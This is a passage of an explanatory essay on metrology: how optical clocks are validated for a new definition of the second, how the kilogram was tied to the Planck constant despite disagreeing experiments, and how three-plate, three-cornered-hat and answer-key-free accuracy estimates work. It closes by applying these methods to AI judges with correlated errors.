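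These figures come from budgets drawn up like a fountain's, but the uncertainty in each row must be much smaller. When physicists compare clocks in different places, an error of 2 centimetres in one clock's height causes a frequency error of 2 × 10⁻¹⁸, as much as the whole budget allows.

### Why hertz are the wrong unit for the job

One might expect to demonstrate such a clock's accuracy by measuring its frequency in hertz. But a hertz is one cycle per second, and caesium defines the second. Measuring an optical frequency in hertz means counting its cycles while a caesium clock completes 9,192,631,770 of its own, so the fountain's errors enter the result. If the fountain has an uncertainty of 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ and the optical clock 2 × 10⁻¹⁸, the total, in units of 10⁻¹⁶, is:

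√(2² + 0.02²) = 2.0001

For strontium, this is nearly a tenth of a hertz in 429 trillion, and even a perfect optical clock would not noticeably reduce it.

Physicists avoid this problem by measuring the ratio between two optical frequencies. They count how many cycles one clock completes for each cycle of the other, without using seconds. The result is a pure number, and only the two optical clocks and the link between them add to its uncertainty. If each clock contributes 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ and the link adds nothing, the ratio has an uncertainty of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring each frequency against its own caesium fountain and then dividing would make the uncertainty about a hundred times larger.

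### Clocks of the same kind

Physicists know in advance that two clocks using the same isotope must have a frequency ratio of exactly 1, because the atoms are identical. After correcting for gravity and other effects, any deviation from 1 is an error in a clock, a correction or the link between the clocks.

In 2016, French and German physicists reported that strontium clocks in Paris and Braunschweig, connected by 1,415 kilometres of optical fibre, agreed within an uncertainty of 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. If the clocks had independent errors of 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ each, as good fountain clocks might, they would typically have differed by 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, more than ten times that uncertainty. The comparison therefore showed, without needing a fountain clock, that the strontium clocks were better than the fountains, unless the two shared an error.

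Agreement at the level of the newest uncertainty budgets is much harder to show. Weyers counts three comparisons in which clocks of the same kind agreed to within 5 × 10⁻¹⁸, at NIST, Germany's national metrology institute PTB, and the Japanese research institute RIKEN. Both clocks in each comparison belonged to the same institute, so they may share designs, equipment and staff, and therefore mistakes. As of November 2024, no two institutes had achieved such agreement with each other.

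### Clocks of different kinds

Two strontium clocks could also share an error because they use the same atom. A clock that uses a different atom responds differently to heat, magnetism and the lasers, so comparing it with a strontium clock is more likely to reveal such an error. But nobody knows beforehand what the ratio of the two clocks' frequencies should be, since theorists cannot calculate the frequencies to anything like 18 digits. A single measurement of the ratio therefore tests very little until another laboratory measures the same ratio with its own clocks, or physicists combine it with other ratios.

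The usual way to combine them is loop closure. For any three frequencies A, B and C:

A/B × B/C × C/A = 1

In 2021, the Boulder Atomic Clock Optical Network, a collaboration centred on NIST and JILA, published the ratios between an aluminium-ion clock, an ytterbium clock and a strontium clock. Their uncertainties were between 6 and 8 × 10⁻¹⁸. Multiplying two of the ratios predicts the third:

aluminium/ytterbium × ytterbium/strontium = 2.162887127516663703 × 1.207507039343337848 = 2.611701431781463023

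The directly measured aluminium/strontium ratio was 2.611701431781463025. The two values differ by less than one part in 10¹⁸, well within the uncertainties.

When the same three clocks supply all three ratios, closure can't reveal a constant error in any of them. If the strontium clock ran fast by a constant fraction, for example, both ratios with strontium in the denominator would be lower by that same fraction, and the loop would still close. Closure does test the combs, the links and whether the clocks stayed steady between measurements.

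Closure is a stronger test if different laboratories supply the ratios. Suppose that one laboratory measures A/B, another B/C and a third C/A, each with its own clocks, and write a₁ for the fractional error of the first laboratory's A clock, and so on. The loop then misses 1 by about:

(a₁ − a₃) + (b₂ − b₁) + (c₃ − c₂)

Comparing two clocks of the same kind reveals an error in one of them, but an error they share cancels out, such as a wrong value for how strontium atoms respond to heat. Comparing three clocks in pairs can also help physicists estimate how unsteady each one is.

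Larger campaigns have produced the data for such tests. According to Weyers, comparisons over European fibre links in 2022 and 2023 involved up to 11 optical clocks, and in 2023 physicists took transportable clocks from Japan and Germany to other laboratories in Europe. The Consultative Committee for Time and Frequency (CCTF), the expert body that advises on the definition of the second, reported "noticeable inconsistencies" in some comparisons and in the worldwide set of ratios (CCTF, 2025). The document does not give their sizes, but the committee asks institutes to understand and remove them. At least some clocks or links must have errors that are missing from their uncertainty budgets or understated there.

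The claim that optical clocks can be better than caesium fountains is about as secure as any in metrology, because it requires agreement only somewhat below 10⁻¹⁶. The larger claim, that they are better by a factor of a hundred or more, still depends mainly on the uncertainty budgets of individual laboratories.

### What it takes to change the definition

*Roadmap towards the redefinition of the second* (2023) sets out criteria that optical clocks must meet before the CCTF will recommend a new definition of the second. Uncertainty budgets alone are not enough. Weyers reports how far optical clocks had met the eight mandatory criteria by November 2024, and notes little progress since 2022.

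| Requirement | Threshold | Achieved by November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty budgets of optical clocks | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 30–50% |
| Repeated agreement between institutes | 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | Under 30% |
| Continuity with the caesium second | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 90–100% |
| Regular calibration of International Atomic Time | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 30–50% |
| Sustainable ways to compare distant clocks | 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | Under 70% |
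| Knowledge of gravity at each clock | Adequate for the clocks | 70–90% |
| Room for more accurate clocks later | No known limit at 10⁻¹⁸ | 90–100% |
| Access to the new second for users | Clear instructions and services | 70–90% |

The requirement that would validate the clocks' uncertainty budgets has the lowest score. It calls for three comparisons between clocks of the same kind in different institutes, and for five frequency ratios between clocks that use different kinds of atom, with each ratio measured at least twice by different institutes. In each case the measurements have to agree to within about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸. None of the comparisons or ratios had reached that level.

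In the year to April 2025, optical clocks supplied an average of only 0.5 calibrations of International Atomic Time a month, against 7.5 from caesium fountains, and the optical calibrations were almost always less certain than the best fountain ones. This was because the optical clocks ran for too little of the time and their evaluations were too short for the satellite links. Parker warned in 2012 that most users would see the full benefit of better clocks only if time scales and links also improved.

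LNE-OP's *Optical clocks steering TAI* (2026) reports that a clock in Paris calibrated International Atomic Time from April 2025 to April 2026 with a total uncertainty of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. The criterion requires at least three such calibrations every month for a year, from a set of at least five clocks. In March 2026 the CCTF's president, Noël Dimarcq, told the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) that the clocks' contribution was improving but still insufficient, according to CIPM's *Session I of the 115th meeting* (2026).

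Metrologists also have to choose which atom or atoms will define the second. They could fix the frequency of one kind of atom, as the 1967 definition did, or a weighted average of the frequencies of several. With an average, a laboratory that had only one of those atoms would use measured frequency ratios to realise the second. CIPM's *Session II of the 114th meeting* (2025) records Dimarcq explaining that a major decision would be impossible in 2026 because there was no consensus on either the option or the atom. Dimarcq added that users did not urgently need a new definition. Evidence about accuracy may not settle the choice. In an abstract for the conference session *Redefinition of the Second*, Gaëtano Mileti, a historian of the 1967 decision, notes that it too depended partly on negotiations between institutions.

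In 2019, a redefinition of the second as early as 2026 still seemed possible. The General Conference on Weights and Measures, which makes the final decision, met in October 2026. It voted to stop adding leap seconds to world time from 20 May 2027 and discussed the future redefinition of the second, according to *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒*, a report by Luo (罗, 2026) for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Caesium still defines the second. The next conference is due to decide on the redefinition in 2030. If clocks have not met all the criteria by then, the decision would be postponed until 2034, according to CIPM's *Session III of the 114th meeting* (2025).

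If the conference chooses strontium, it will give strontium's frequency an exact value in hertz, taken from the best measurements against caesium. Those measurements contain the fountains' errors, so the new second may differ from the old one by up to about 3 parts in 10¹⁶, or 10 nanoseconds a year. Nobody will have to correct that error, because the length of the second is set by agreement. From then on, caesium's frequency will have an uncertainty, and physicists will measure it against strontium.

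## How was the kilogram redefined when no better kilogram existed to check against?

In 2019, metrologists redefined the kilogram, which for 130 years had been the mass of one metal cylinder. They had no better kilogram to check the cylinder against, so they tied mass to the Planck constant (h) through two kinds of experiment that have little in common. The experiments did not fully agree when metrologists made the decision, and laboratories still use an agreed average to distribute the kilogram.

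### A cylinder that could not be wrong

The cylinder, called the International Prototype of the Kilogram, is 90% platinum and 10% iridium. National laboratories around the world hold official copies. According to *Metrology part 1*, a guide to measurement for doctors, the copies diverge from the original by about 50 micrograms (µg) per century, or 5 parts in 10⁸, despite careful storage.

A balance shows only the difference between two weights. If a copy matched the prototype in 1889 and was 50 µg heavier a century later, the copy may have gained 50 µg, the prototype may have lost 50 µg, or both may have changed. The kilogram was defined as the prototype's mass, so the prototype was still exactly 1 kilogram and the copy was taken to have gained 50 µg.

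If most of the copies had gained mass relative to the prototype, the prototype could have lost mass. The copies could also have all gained mass together, because they are made of the same alloy and have been through similar storage and cleaning. If every cylinder, including the prototype, had lost the same amount, weighing them against each other would have shown no change. When the redefinition was announced in 2018, BIPM acknowledged that comparison with identical copies was the only way to check the prototype's stability.

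The BIPM's working standards kept losing mass, according to *Report of the 16th meeting* (2017), the minutes of the Consultative Committee for Mass and Related Quantities (CCM), which advises on the kilogram. The BIPM's analysis pointed to one of its three weighing machines, and to wear when the weights were loaded. After staff took out the prototype for a rare calibration campaign in 2014, the BIPM had to make a 35 µg adjustment to the mass unit it had been passing on to other countries.

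### Weighing with electricity

The Kibble balance, named after the British physicist Bryan Kibble, measures a mass without using another mass. A coil of wire hangs from one side of the balance in a magnetic field, and physicists use the coil in two ways.

First they put the mass m on the balance and adjust the current I in the coil until the magnetic force on it equals the weight. If g is the acceleration due to gravity, B the strength of the field and L the length of the wire, then:

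mg = BLI

This would give m if anyone knew BL, but nobody can measure BL directly to a few parts in 10⁸, since the wire is long and the field varies from place to place. So the physicists remove the mass and move the same coil through the same field at a speed v. The motion generates a voltage U:

U = BLv

Dividing the first equation by the second eliminates BL, which leaves:

m = UI / (gv)

For example, suppose BL is 500 in standard units, m is 1 kilogram and v is 1 millimetre per second. The current is then about 19.6 milliamperes and the voltage is 0.5 volts. If the magnet were 1% stronger, the balance would need 1% less current and generate 1% more voltage, so the product of current and voltage would stay the same. The result therefore doesn't depend on the magnet's strength, as long as that strength is steady between the two measurements.

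Rearranged as mgv = UI, the equation sets mechanical power equal to electrical power. *A precise instrument to determine the Planck constant, and the future kilogram* (Haddad, Seifert and colleagues, 2016) explains that two quantum effects connect the electrical side to h. In the Josephson effect, microwaves of frequency f shining on a junction between two superconductors produce a voltage of exactly nhf/2e, where n is a whole number and e is the charge of an electron. In the quantum Hall effect, a thin layer of electrons in a strong magnetic field at low temperature has a resistance of h/(ke²), where k is another whole number.

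Physicists measure the current by passing it through a resistor of known resistance R and measuring the voltage U′ across it, so that I = U′/R. They compare both voltages with Josephson voltages, and the resistor with a quantum Hall resistance. The electrical power is then:

UI = (nhf / 2e) × (n′hf′ / 2e) × (ke² / h) = (nn′k / 4) × hff′

The electron's charge cancels, and so does one factor of h. The mass is therefore:

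m = (nn′k / 4) × hff′ / (gv)

Apart from h, everything on the right is a whole number, a frequency, a speed or an acceleration. Physicists can measure these with clocks and lasers, which need only the second and the metre. Before 2019, they put a known mass on the balance and solved the equation for h, but since then they have taken h as given and solved for the mass.

Applying this simple equation takes a great deal of work. Gravity weakens by about 3 parts in 10⁷ per metre of height, so an error of 3 centimetres in the height at which g applies changes the result for a 1-kilogram weight by about 10 µg. The force and the motion also have to be accurately vertical. *Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) reports that Türkiye's laboratory added three motors to align the magnet of its balance, which cut the uncertainty from misalignment from 40 parts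 per billion to 22 (from 40 µg to 22 µg for a 1-kilogram weight).

### Counting atoms

Physicists can also find the mass of a crystal by counting its atoms and multiplying by the mass of one atom. They use a nearly perfect sphere of silicon, about 94 millimetres across, and call this the X-ray crystal density method. Silicon atoms in a crystal form a regular pattern of tiny cubes, with eight atoms to a cube. If V is the volume of the sphere and a is the width of a cube, the number of atoms is:

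N = 8V / a³

A one-kilogram silicon sphere contains about 2 × 10²⁵ atoms. Physicists use X-rays to measure the width of the tiny cubes that repeat throughout the crystal, and laser light to measure the sphere's diameter. Because the volume depends on the third power of the diameter, an error of 0.3 nanometres in the diameter, roughly the size of an atom, would change the calculated mass by about 10 µg. Natural silicon contains atoms of three different masses, so the spheres are made almost entirely of silicon-28. Physicists also have to correct for missing or foreign atoms in the crystal and for the thin layer of oxide and other material on its surface.

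It may seem odd that counting atoms has anything to do with h. The link is the mass of the electron, which physicists can calculate from h and the light that hydrogen emits:

m(electron) = 2hR / (cα²)

Here R is the Rydberg constant, which describes the spectrum of hydrogen, c is the speed of light, and α is the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism. Other experiments have measured how many times heavier a silicon atom is than an electron. Multiplying the electron's mass by this ratio gives the mass of one silicon atom, and multiplying that by N gives the mass of the sphere before the surface correction. Anyone who already knows the sphere's mass in kilograms can therefore solve for h. *The New Kilogram Definition and its Implications for High-Precision Mass Tolerance Classes* notes that converting an atom count to h adds negligible uncertainty, because physicists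 know the other constants so well.

The two methods are subject to different errors, such as a misaligned coil in a Kibble balance or a mismeasured oxide layer on a sphere. The balances also rely on the theory of the Josephson and quantum Hall effects, so a small error in that theory would make their value of h differ from the spheres' value. Agreement between the methods is therefore evidence for the theory as well as the instruments. Before 2019, though, both methods relied on weights calibrated against the prototype, so a calibration mistake could have shifted both values of h together.

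### The conditions for a change

CCM (2013) set four conditions for fixing the value of h:

- At least three independent experiments, including both Kibble balances and silicon spheres, give consistent values of h, each with an uncertainty of no more than 5 parts in 10⁸.
- At least one of these has an uncertainty of no more than 2 parts in 10⁸.
- Laboratories have compared the weights used in the experiments, and the BIPM's own standards, as directly as possible with the prototype.
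- Laboratories have tested the procedures for realising the new kilogram and passing it on.

The limit of 2 parts in 10⁸ corresponds to 20 µg, which was also the committee's target for realising the kilogram after the redefinition. The direct-comparison condition was the safeguard against a shared calibration error.

Five laboratories carried out the test of procedures in 2016. Each calibrated weights using its own balance or sphere and sent them to the BIPM. Four of the five results agreed to within one standard uncertainty and the other to within two. When asked at the CCM meeting in May 2017 how the agreement could be so good, Lars Nielsen of the Danish metrology institute replied that the participants had in effect already known what the results would be. Alan Steele of Canada's National Research Council disagreed and described how rigorously the council had produced its data. If Nielsen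 was right, the test was weaker evidence than it looked, since people who know the expected answer may stop looking for errors once they reach it.

### The experiments disagree

By the time of that meeting, there were new values of h, and they did not all agree. Nielsen applied a chi-squared test, which uses the same sum of squared distances from the mean as the Birge ratio for the caesium fountains. For the results with uncertainties below 5 parts in 10⁸, chance alone would produce at least this much disagreement only 2.2% of the time. For three independent experiments (NRC's balance, NIST's balance and the newest silicon sphere), the probability was 0.15%.

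The disagreement lay within each method rather than between the two. Enrico Massa of Italy's metrology institute pointed out that NIST and NRC had obtained different results from the same physical principle, and that measurements of silicon spheres made from different crystals also disagreed. Some laboratories evidently had errors missing from their uncertainty budgets. The minutes call this "dark uncertainty", meaning uncertainty from unidentified effects.

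Nielsen described three ways to proceed. The committee could leave out the newest sphere result, which would make the rest consistent, but the German and Japanese laboratories trusted that result more than the earlier sphere results. It could enlarge every stated uncertainty by a factor of 1.53. Or it could use only the three independent experiments and enlarge their uncertainties by a factor of 2.55. The third option would raise NRC's uncertainty from 9 parts per billion to 23, so no experiment would meet the limit of 20. The combined value of h would still have an uncertainty of 17 parts per billion, about what three experiments that barely met the 2013 limits would have given. Nielsen concluded that the conditions had been met "in spirit".

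Germany's PTB said that the conditions for redefinition had not been met and asked for a four-year delay. PTB's Frank Härtig argued that the recommended value of the Planck constant had shifted since 1998 by the equivalent of 200 µg in a kilogram and might keep shifting. Antonio Possolo of NIST replied that the shift was not significant given the uncertainty of the older values. NIST's Carl Williams said that some of those values could now be discounted. When asked what had gone wrong in one of NIST's own earlier experiments, he could only say that NIST assumed the electronics were at fault.

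The disagreement mattered more for some uses of the kilogram than for others. Joachim Ullrich of PTB noted that a 70 µg discrepancy between laboratories was close to the 83 µg uncertainty needed to calibrate the most accurate class of commercial weights. If each country had used its own experiment, certificates from different countries might have disagreed noticeably. Steele proposed that all laboratories use a single pooled value until their experiments agreed. This was a concession from NRC, which had built its balance to realise the kilogram independently.

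The committee accepted the pooled value and recommended going ahead with the redefinition. In 2013 it had asked for experiments that "yield consistent values". CCM (2017) lists this condition as met but leaves out the word "consistent", and states separately that the most precise results fail the standard chi-squared test. The committee expected the pooled value to be good enough for even the most demanding uses.

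The final value came from CODATA, an international committee that combines measurements of the fundamental constants. Its method, as Williams explained at the meeting, is to enlarge the uncertainties until the results are consistent and only very rarely to exclude any. *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2024) describes a special adjustment in the summer of 2017 that produced exact values for h, the electron's charge, the Boltzmann constant and the Avogadro constant. These became the basis of the revised International System of Units, which took effect on 20 May 2019 and also changed the definitions of the ampere, the kelvin and the mole. The Planck constant is now exactly:

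h = 6.626 070 15 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds

This resolved the disagreement for practical purposes only. Enlarging an uncertainty makes the stated figure more honest but leaves the unknown error in place.

### Where the uncertainty went

All of these experiments measured the relation between h and the mass of the prototype. The measured relation is uncertain, but physicists can choose which of the two quantities to define as exact. Before May 2019, the prototype was exactly 1 kilogram and the value of h was uncertain by about 10 parts per billion. Then h became exact, and the prototype's mass became 1 kilogram with an uncertainty of 10 µg, which is the same proportion.

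| | Planck constant | Mass of the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Before 20 May 2019 | Uncertain by about 10 parts per billion | Exactly 1 kg |
| From 20 May 2019 | Exact | 1 kg, uncertain by 10 µg |

Possolo had told the 2017 meeting that the uncertainty in h would not "evaporate" when the value was fixed, but would pass to the mass scale. Suppose the chosen value was 10 parts per billion too high, measured in old kilograms. Fixing the value doesn't change h itself, so the new kilogram would have to be 10 parts per billion lighter than the old one to make the value correct. The prototype would then have a mass of 1 kilogram plus 10 µg.

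The committee wanted precise measurements of the Planck constant, h, before the change. Any value of h would have given a valid definition of the kilogram, but a badly chosen one would have meant adjusting every scale in the world. Choosing the best measured value kept the size of the unit the same to within about 10 µg.

The immediate gain was the prospect of better measurements. In the old system, the uncertainty of h could never have fallen below that of comparisons with an ageing cylinder. Now any laboratory in the world can realise the kilogram more accurately by building a better balance.

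### Three comparisons since 2019

The BIPM periodically checks whether different laboratories' kilograms agree. Each laboratory uses its balance or sphere to find the mass of one or two 1-kilogram weights, then sends them to the BIPM, which compares them all on one machine. The BIPM's working standards are the common reference. Stock and colleagues point out that for this purpose the reference has to be stable but does not have to be accurate, because its error cancels.

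To keep the reference stable, the BIPM uses six of its 12 platinum-iridium standards throughout the year, three once a year and three once every five years. The seldom-used standards have had less chance to wear, so comparing the groups shows how much mass those used more often have lost. Stock and Davidson's *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram* (2026) puts the uncertainty of this reference at 5 µg over the six years to 2025.

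In the table of results, the weighted mean is relative to the old mass scale, which was based on the prototype. A negative number means that the same weight has a slightly lower mass in the new experiments than on the old scale.

| | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Weighted mean | −18.8 µg | −15.2 µg | −10.7 µg |
| Uncertainty of the mean | 7.5 µg | 7.4 µg | 6.4 µg |
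| Canada's result minus Germany's | 36 µg | 50 µg | 28 µg |

Canada's Kibble balance and Germany's silicon spheres have been among the most precise experiments throughout. In 2021 their results differed by 50 µg, too much to be chance given a combined uncertainty of 18 µg. The German institute, PTB, later found an error in how it measured the layer on a sphere's surface, which it does using the X-rays the layer emits. Its software had sometimes overestimated the background in those measurements, so PTB had underestimated the amount of oxygen on the surface. Correcting this added about 14 µg to the mass of each sphere. PTB's old data suggest that a similar error had affected its 2019 and 2021 results.

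Nobody could have discovered this error from PTB's uncertainty budget, which assumed that the software worked. The comparison showed that something was wrong, but not which laboratory was at fault. The correction accounts for only about half of the change in PTB's result between 2021 and 2024. PTB's results for its two travelling weights still differ by about 14 µg, as they did in 2021, and an investigation in 2023 and 2024 did not find the cause.

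China's laboratory sent two weights in 2024, and its results for them were inconsistent by 195 µg. The BIPM suggested that one of the weights might have changed mass after the laboratory measured it, but neither party could find a reason. They agreed to leave that weight out of the results.

The 2024 results were consistent overall, with a chi-squared sum of 5.5 against a failure threshold of 16.9. More than half of the 5.5 came from Canada's result, which was 20 µg above the mean, slightly more than two standard uncertainties. Grouping the published results by method gives a weighted mean of −6.7 µg for the seven balances and −19.4 µg for the German and Japanese spheres. If the laboratories' errors are independent, the difference of 12.7 µg has an uncertainty of about 14 µg. The two methods, which share almost no equipment, therefore agree to about one part in 10⁸.

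The ten laboratories' results are not all independent, however. Taiwan's laboratory measured only the surface of its sphere and took the volume, the crystal spacing and the mass of the atoms from PTB, which also calibrated the samples used for the surface measurement. Japan's sphere and one of Germany's two reference spheres come from the same international project, which supplied values for several of their properties. An error in these shared values would affect more than one laboratory, and the chi-squared test would be unlikely to detect it.

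The results partly support PTB's objections in 2017. The weighted mean has stayed within 19 µg of the old scale, so the drift of 200 µg has not continued. But PTB was right that the experiments contained errors nobody understood, including one of its own.

### A kilogram by agreement

The pooled value that Steele proposed is now called the consensus value. The CCM's *Guide to the Consensus Value of the kilogram* (2025) describes it as the world's best estimate of the kilogram. Even a laboratory with its own Kibble balance is expected to use the consensus value when it calibrates weights for customers. In practice, the BIPM still uses its metal standards to pass on the unit, with a correction that metrologists update after each comparison.

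| From | Mass of the prototype | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2019 | 1 kg | 10 µg |
| 1 February 2021 | 1 kg − 2 µg | 20 µg |
| 1 March 2023 | 1 kg − 7 µg | 20 µg |
| 1 March 2026 | 1 kg − 12 µg | 20 µg |

The latest figure depends on the experiments and on a limit on how much it can change at once. CCM's *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2026* (2026) explains that the rule is to take the unweighted mean of the last three comparisons. That mean was −14.9 µg, which would have changed the previous value by about 8 µg. The committee may limit each change to 5 µg, so that the unit does not jump whenever a laboratory joins or improves its equipment. It applied the limit and arrived at −12 µg.

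The uncertainty is also partly a matter of policy. Stock and Davidson calculate a statistical uncertainty of 4.7 µg for the mean, but the committee had decided in advance to state 20 µg unless the data required a larger figure. An uncertainty of 20 µg is typical of a well-developed experiment and large enough to cover the disagreement between the best ones. The larger figure is easier to defend because laboratories keep finding errors. It also makes the 3 µg difference between the calculated and adopted values unimportant.

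The arrangement is meant to be temporary. One of the criteria for ending it is that at least five experiments give consistent results in two comparisons in a row. Stock and colleagues find that each laboratory's results since 2019 agree with one another within their uncertainties, which is encouraging. The CCM plans the next comparison for 2027. Until the committee is satisfied with how well the experiments agree, no single laboratory's experiment will serve as the source of the kilogram, and the official unit's uncertainty will remain larger than those reported for the best experiments.

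### What the redefinition required

Metrologists needed four things to replace the prototype without a better kilogram.

Metrologists needed to define the kilogram by a quantity that does not change. A new metal cylinder, however well made, would have raised the same doubts as the old one. They chose the Planck constant, h, which as far as physicists know is the same everywhere and at all times, so a laboratory that gets a different result next year can look for the fault in its equipment.

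The redefinition also needed a theory that connects the Planck constant, h, to mass. The speed of light is just as constant as h, but on its own it gives no way to weigh anything. The equations for the Kibble balance and the silicon sphere connect h to mass, and other experiments had tested the physics behind them. Replacing the caesium second requires less theory, because the old and new clocks both measure frequency. A proposal to use text prediction as a common measure of AI capability requires more theory, because prediction and capability are different things.

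Independent ways of measuring the same quantity were necessary because every experiment had errors that its builders did not know about. Their independence depends on whether they could share an error, and the number of laboratories is a poor guide to that. Canada and the United States got different results with the same kind of balance, and the result from Taiwan's sphere could include an error made in Germany.

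Finally, the old and new standards had to overlap. Physicists could choose a value for h that kept the kilogram the same size only because they had compared the prototype with the weights in their experiments while it was still the standard. Without this comparison, the new kilogram would have been just as well defined, but nobody could have said how a mass measured in 2020 related to one measured in 2010.

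## Can imperfect instruments reveal one another's errors?

If two instruments disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. With three or more, metrologists can sometimes work out how much each instrument contributes to the disagreements, and so identify the best one without a better instrument to compare it against. They have to assume that the instruments' errors are unrelated. Statisticians use similar methods to estimate how accurately people and AI systems answer questions when there is no answer key. Current language models make many of the same errors, which undermines most of these methods.

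### Three iron plates

Engineers need flat surfaces to measure from, and one way to make them is to file and grind two iron plates until they fit together. According to the Science Museum Group's catalogue entry *Two Whitworth surface plates 6" x 4" in box*, such plates can fit even though one bulges and the other has a matching hollow. The nineteenth-century engineer Joseph Whitworth, following Henry Maudslay, avoided this problem by matching three plates.

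To see why a third plate helps, let a, b and c be the heights of the plates above a perfect plane at some point, with hollows counted as negative. Two plates fit if every bump on one meets an equal hollow on the other. If all three pairings fit, then:

a + b = 0, a + c = 0, b + c = 0

The first two equations give b = c. The third then requires b and c to be zero, so a is zero too. All three plates are flat, and the engineer did not need a flat plate to compare them with. According to *The testing of plane surfaces*, a Royal Society paper from 1912, this is the only way to originate a true plane.

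Three plates with the same error can still pass the test if the engineer always compares them in the same orientation. *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces* describes three saddle-shaped plates, each with two opposite corners high and the other two low. Laying one plate face down on another swaps its left and right sides, so every high corner meets a low one and all three pairings fit. If the engineer gives one plate a quarter-turn, high corners meet high corners and the plates no longer fit.

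### The three-cornered hat

Most instruments also make random errors, which change from one reading to the next. Metrologists estimate these errors with the three-cornered hat, a method Gray and Allan described in *A Method for Estimating the Frequency Stability of an Individual Oscillator* in 1974. It uses the variance of an instrument's errors, the average squared distance of the errors from their mean.

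Suppose that instruments A, B and C measure the same quantity many times. Subtracting B's reading from A's cancels the true value and leaves the difference between their errors. If the errors are independent, their variances add:

var(A − B) = var(A) + var(B)

var(A − C) = var(A) + var(C)

var(B − C) = var(B) + var(C)

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third leaves 2 var(A), so:

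var(A) = ½[var(A − B) + var(A − C) − var(B − C)]

For example, if the differences A − B, A − C and B − C have variances of 5, 10 and 13, then var(A) = ½(5 + 10 − 13) = 1. The same calculation gives 4 for B and 9 for C. A's typical error is therefore half the size of B's and a third the size of C's. Calibrating A against B alone could not have shown this.

Gray and Allan tested the three-cornered hat method on a computer simulation of eight caesium clocks over 800 days. From one day to the next, one clock was about ten times steadier than the rest. Using only the time differences between clocks, the method gave an estimate very close to that clock's true instability. The noise of the poorer clocks averages out over many readings, but with too few readings it can hide the good clock's performance. The method also cannot detect constant errors, because it measures steadiness rather than accuracy.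 A clock that always runs fast by the same amount has a variance of zero.

Gray and Allan did not consider independence a serious limitation, because anyone who cares enough about a clock to measure its stability has probably isolated it well. If two clocks do share errors, for instance because they stand in the same warm room, the equation for that pair gains a term:

var(A − B) = var(A) + var(B) − 2 cov(A, B)

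The covariance, cov(A, B), measures how much the two errors rise and fall together. If it is 1 in the example above, the variance of A − B drops from 5 to 3, and the estimates for A, B and C become 0, 3 and 10. Instrument A appears perfect, B appears better than it is, and C, the only one with independent errors, appears worse than it is.

Shared errors can also change the ranking. Suppose instead that B and C share errors with a covariance of 3. Their correlation is again 0.5, where 1 means that the errors always move together. The differences then have variances of 5, 10 and 7, which give estimates of 4 for A, 1 for B and 6 for C. B therefore appears to be the best instrument, although A actually is. The user could not detect this mistake from the three variances, because independent instruments with error variances of 4, 1 and 6 would produce the same ones.

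Shared errors are sometimes detectable. *Estimating the stability of N clocks with correlations* (2000) notes that correlated clocks can produce negative variance estimates, although a true variance cannot be negative. A fourth instrument, D, allows another check. If all four are independent, var(A − B) + var(C − D) must equal var(A − C) + var(B − D), since both sums contain each instrument's variance once. If only A and B share errors, the first sum is smaller than the second. But an error common to all four instruments cancels from every difference, so adding more instruments with the same error would not reveal it.

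### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The three-cornered hat has a close counterpart for answers that are either right or wrong. Suppose that three judges, who may be people or AI systems, answer the same yes-or-no questions, and that nobody knows the correct answers. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the judges' true accuracies. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent:

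agreement(1, 2) = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Let d = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a judge who is always right. The equation then becomes:

2 × agreement(1, 2) − 1 = d₁d₂

Write x₁₂ for the left-hand side, and x₁₃ and x₂₃ for the other two pairs. Then:

d₁² = x₁₂ × x₁₃ / x₂₃

If the pairs agree on 86%, 77% and 74% of the questions, the values of x are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. This gives d₁ = 0.9, so the first judge is right 95% of the time. The other two are right 90% and 80% of the time. Three judges who were *wrong* 95%, 90% and 80% of the time would agree just as often, so the method also requires that most of the judges do better than chance.

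Now suppose the second and third judges are both wrong on 6% of the questions, instead of the 2% expected if their errors were independent. Their accuracies have not changed, but they now agree on 82% of the questions. The formula now gives accuracies of 89%, 96% and 85%, so a correlation of only 0.33 between two judges' errors is enough to drop the best judge to second place.

Dawid and Skene published a more general method in 1979. It allows any number of judges and possible answers, and each judge can have different error rates for different true answers. The method starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates each judge's error rates from that guess. It then uses those rates to give more weight to the better judges and make a new guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge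 via Ising Models* (2026) contrasts this approach with one that models correlations among AI judges, which arise from overlapping training data, shared designs and reused prompts.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate a test for a disease and no existing test is fully reliable. Hui and Walter's method uses two tests on two populations. In each population, the share of subjects who test positive on both is:

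P(+, +) = s₁s₂q + (1 − t₁)(1 − t₂)(1 − q)

Here s is the chance that a test detects the disease, t is the chance that it gives a healthy subject a negative result, and q is the share of the population with the disease. Each population yields three independent frequencies like this one, so two populations yield six. There are also six unknowns, because s and t each have a value for each of the two tests and q has one for each population.

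*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the assumptions. The disease must be more common in one population than in the other, each test must perform equally well in both, and the tests must be independent once the animal's true condition is known. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* explains that independence means that, for an animal known to be infected, the result of one test does not help predict the result of the other. The independence assumption often fails. In *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, the researchers could not assume independence for two antibody tests on sheep and goats because both measured the same biological process. They had to add terms for the correlation, each of which is another unknown.

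An AI evaluator could treat two judges as the tests, and the answers of an old and a new system as the populations. Each judge would then need to be as good at spotting the new system's mistakes as the old one's. That is doubtful if the new system is more capable, since its remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot.

### Certifying that a system has passed the human level

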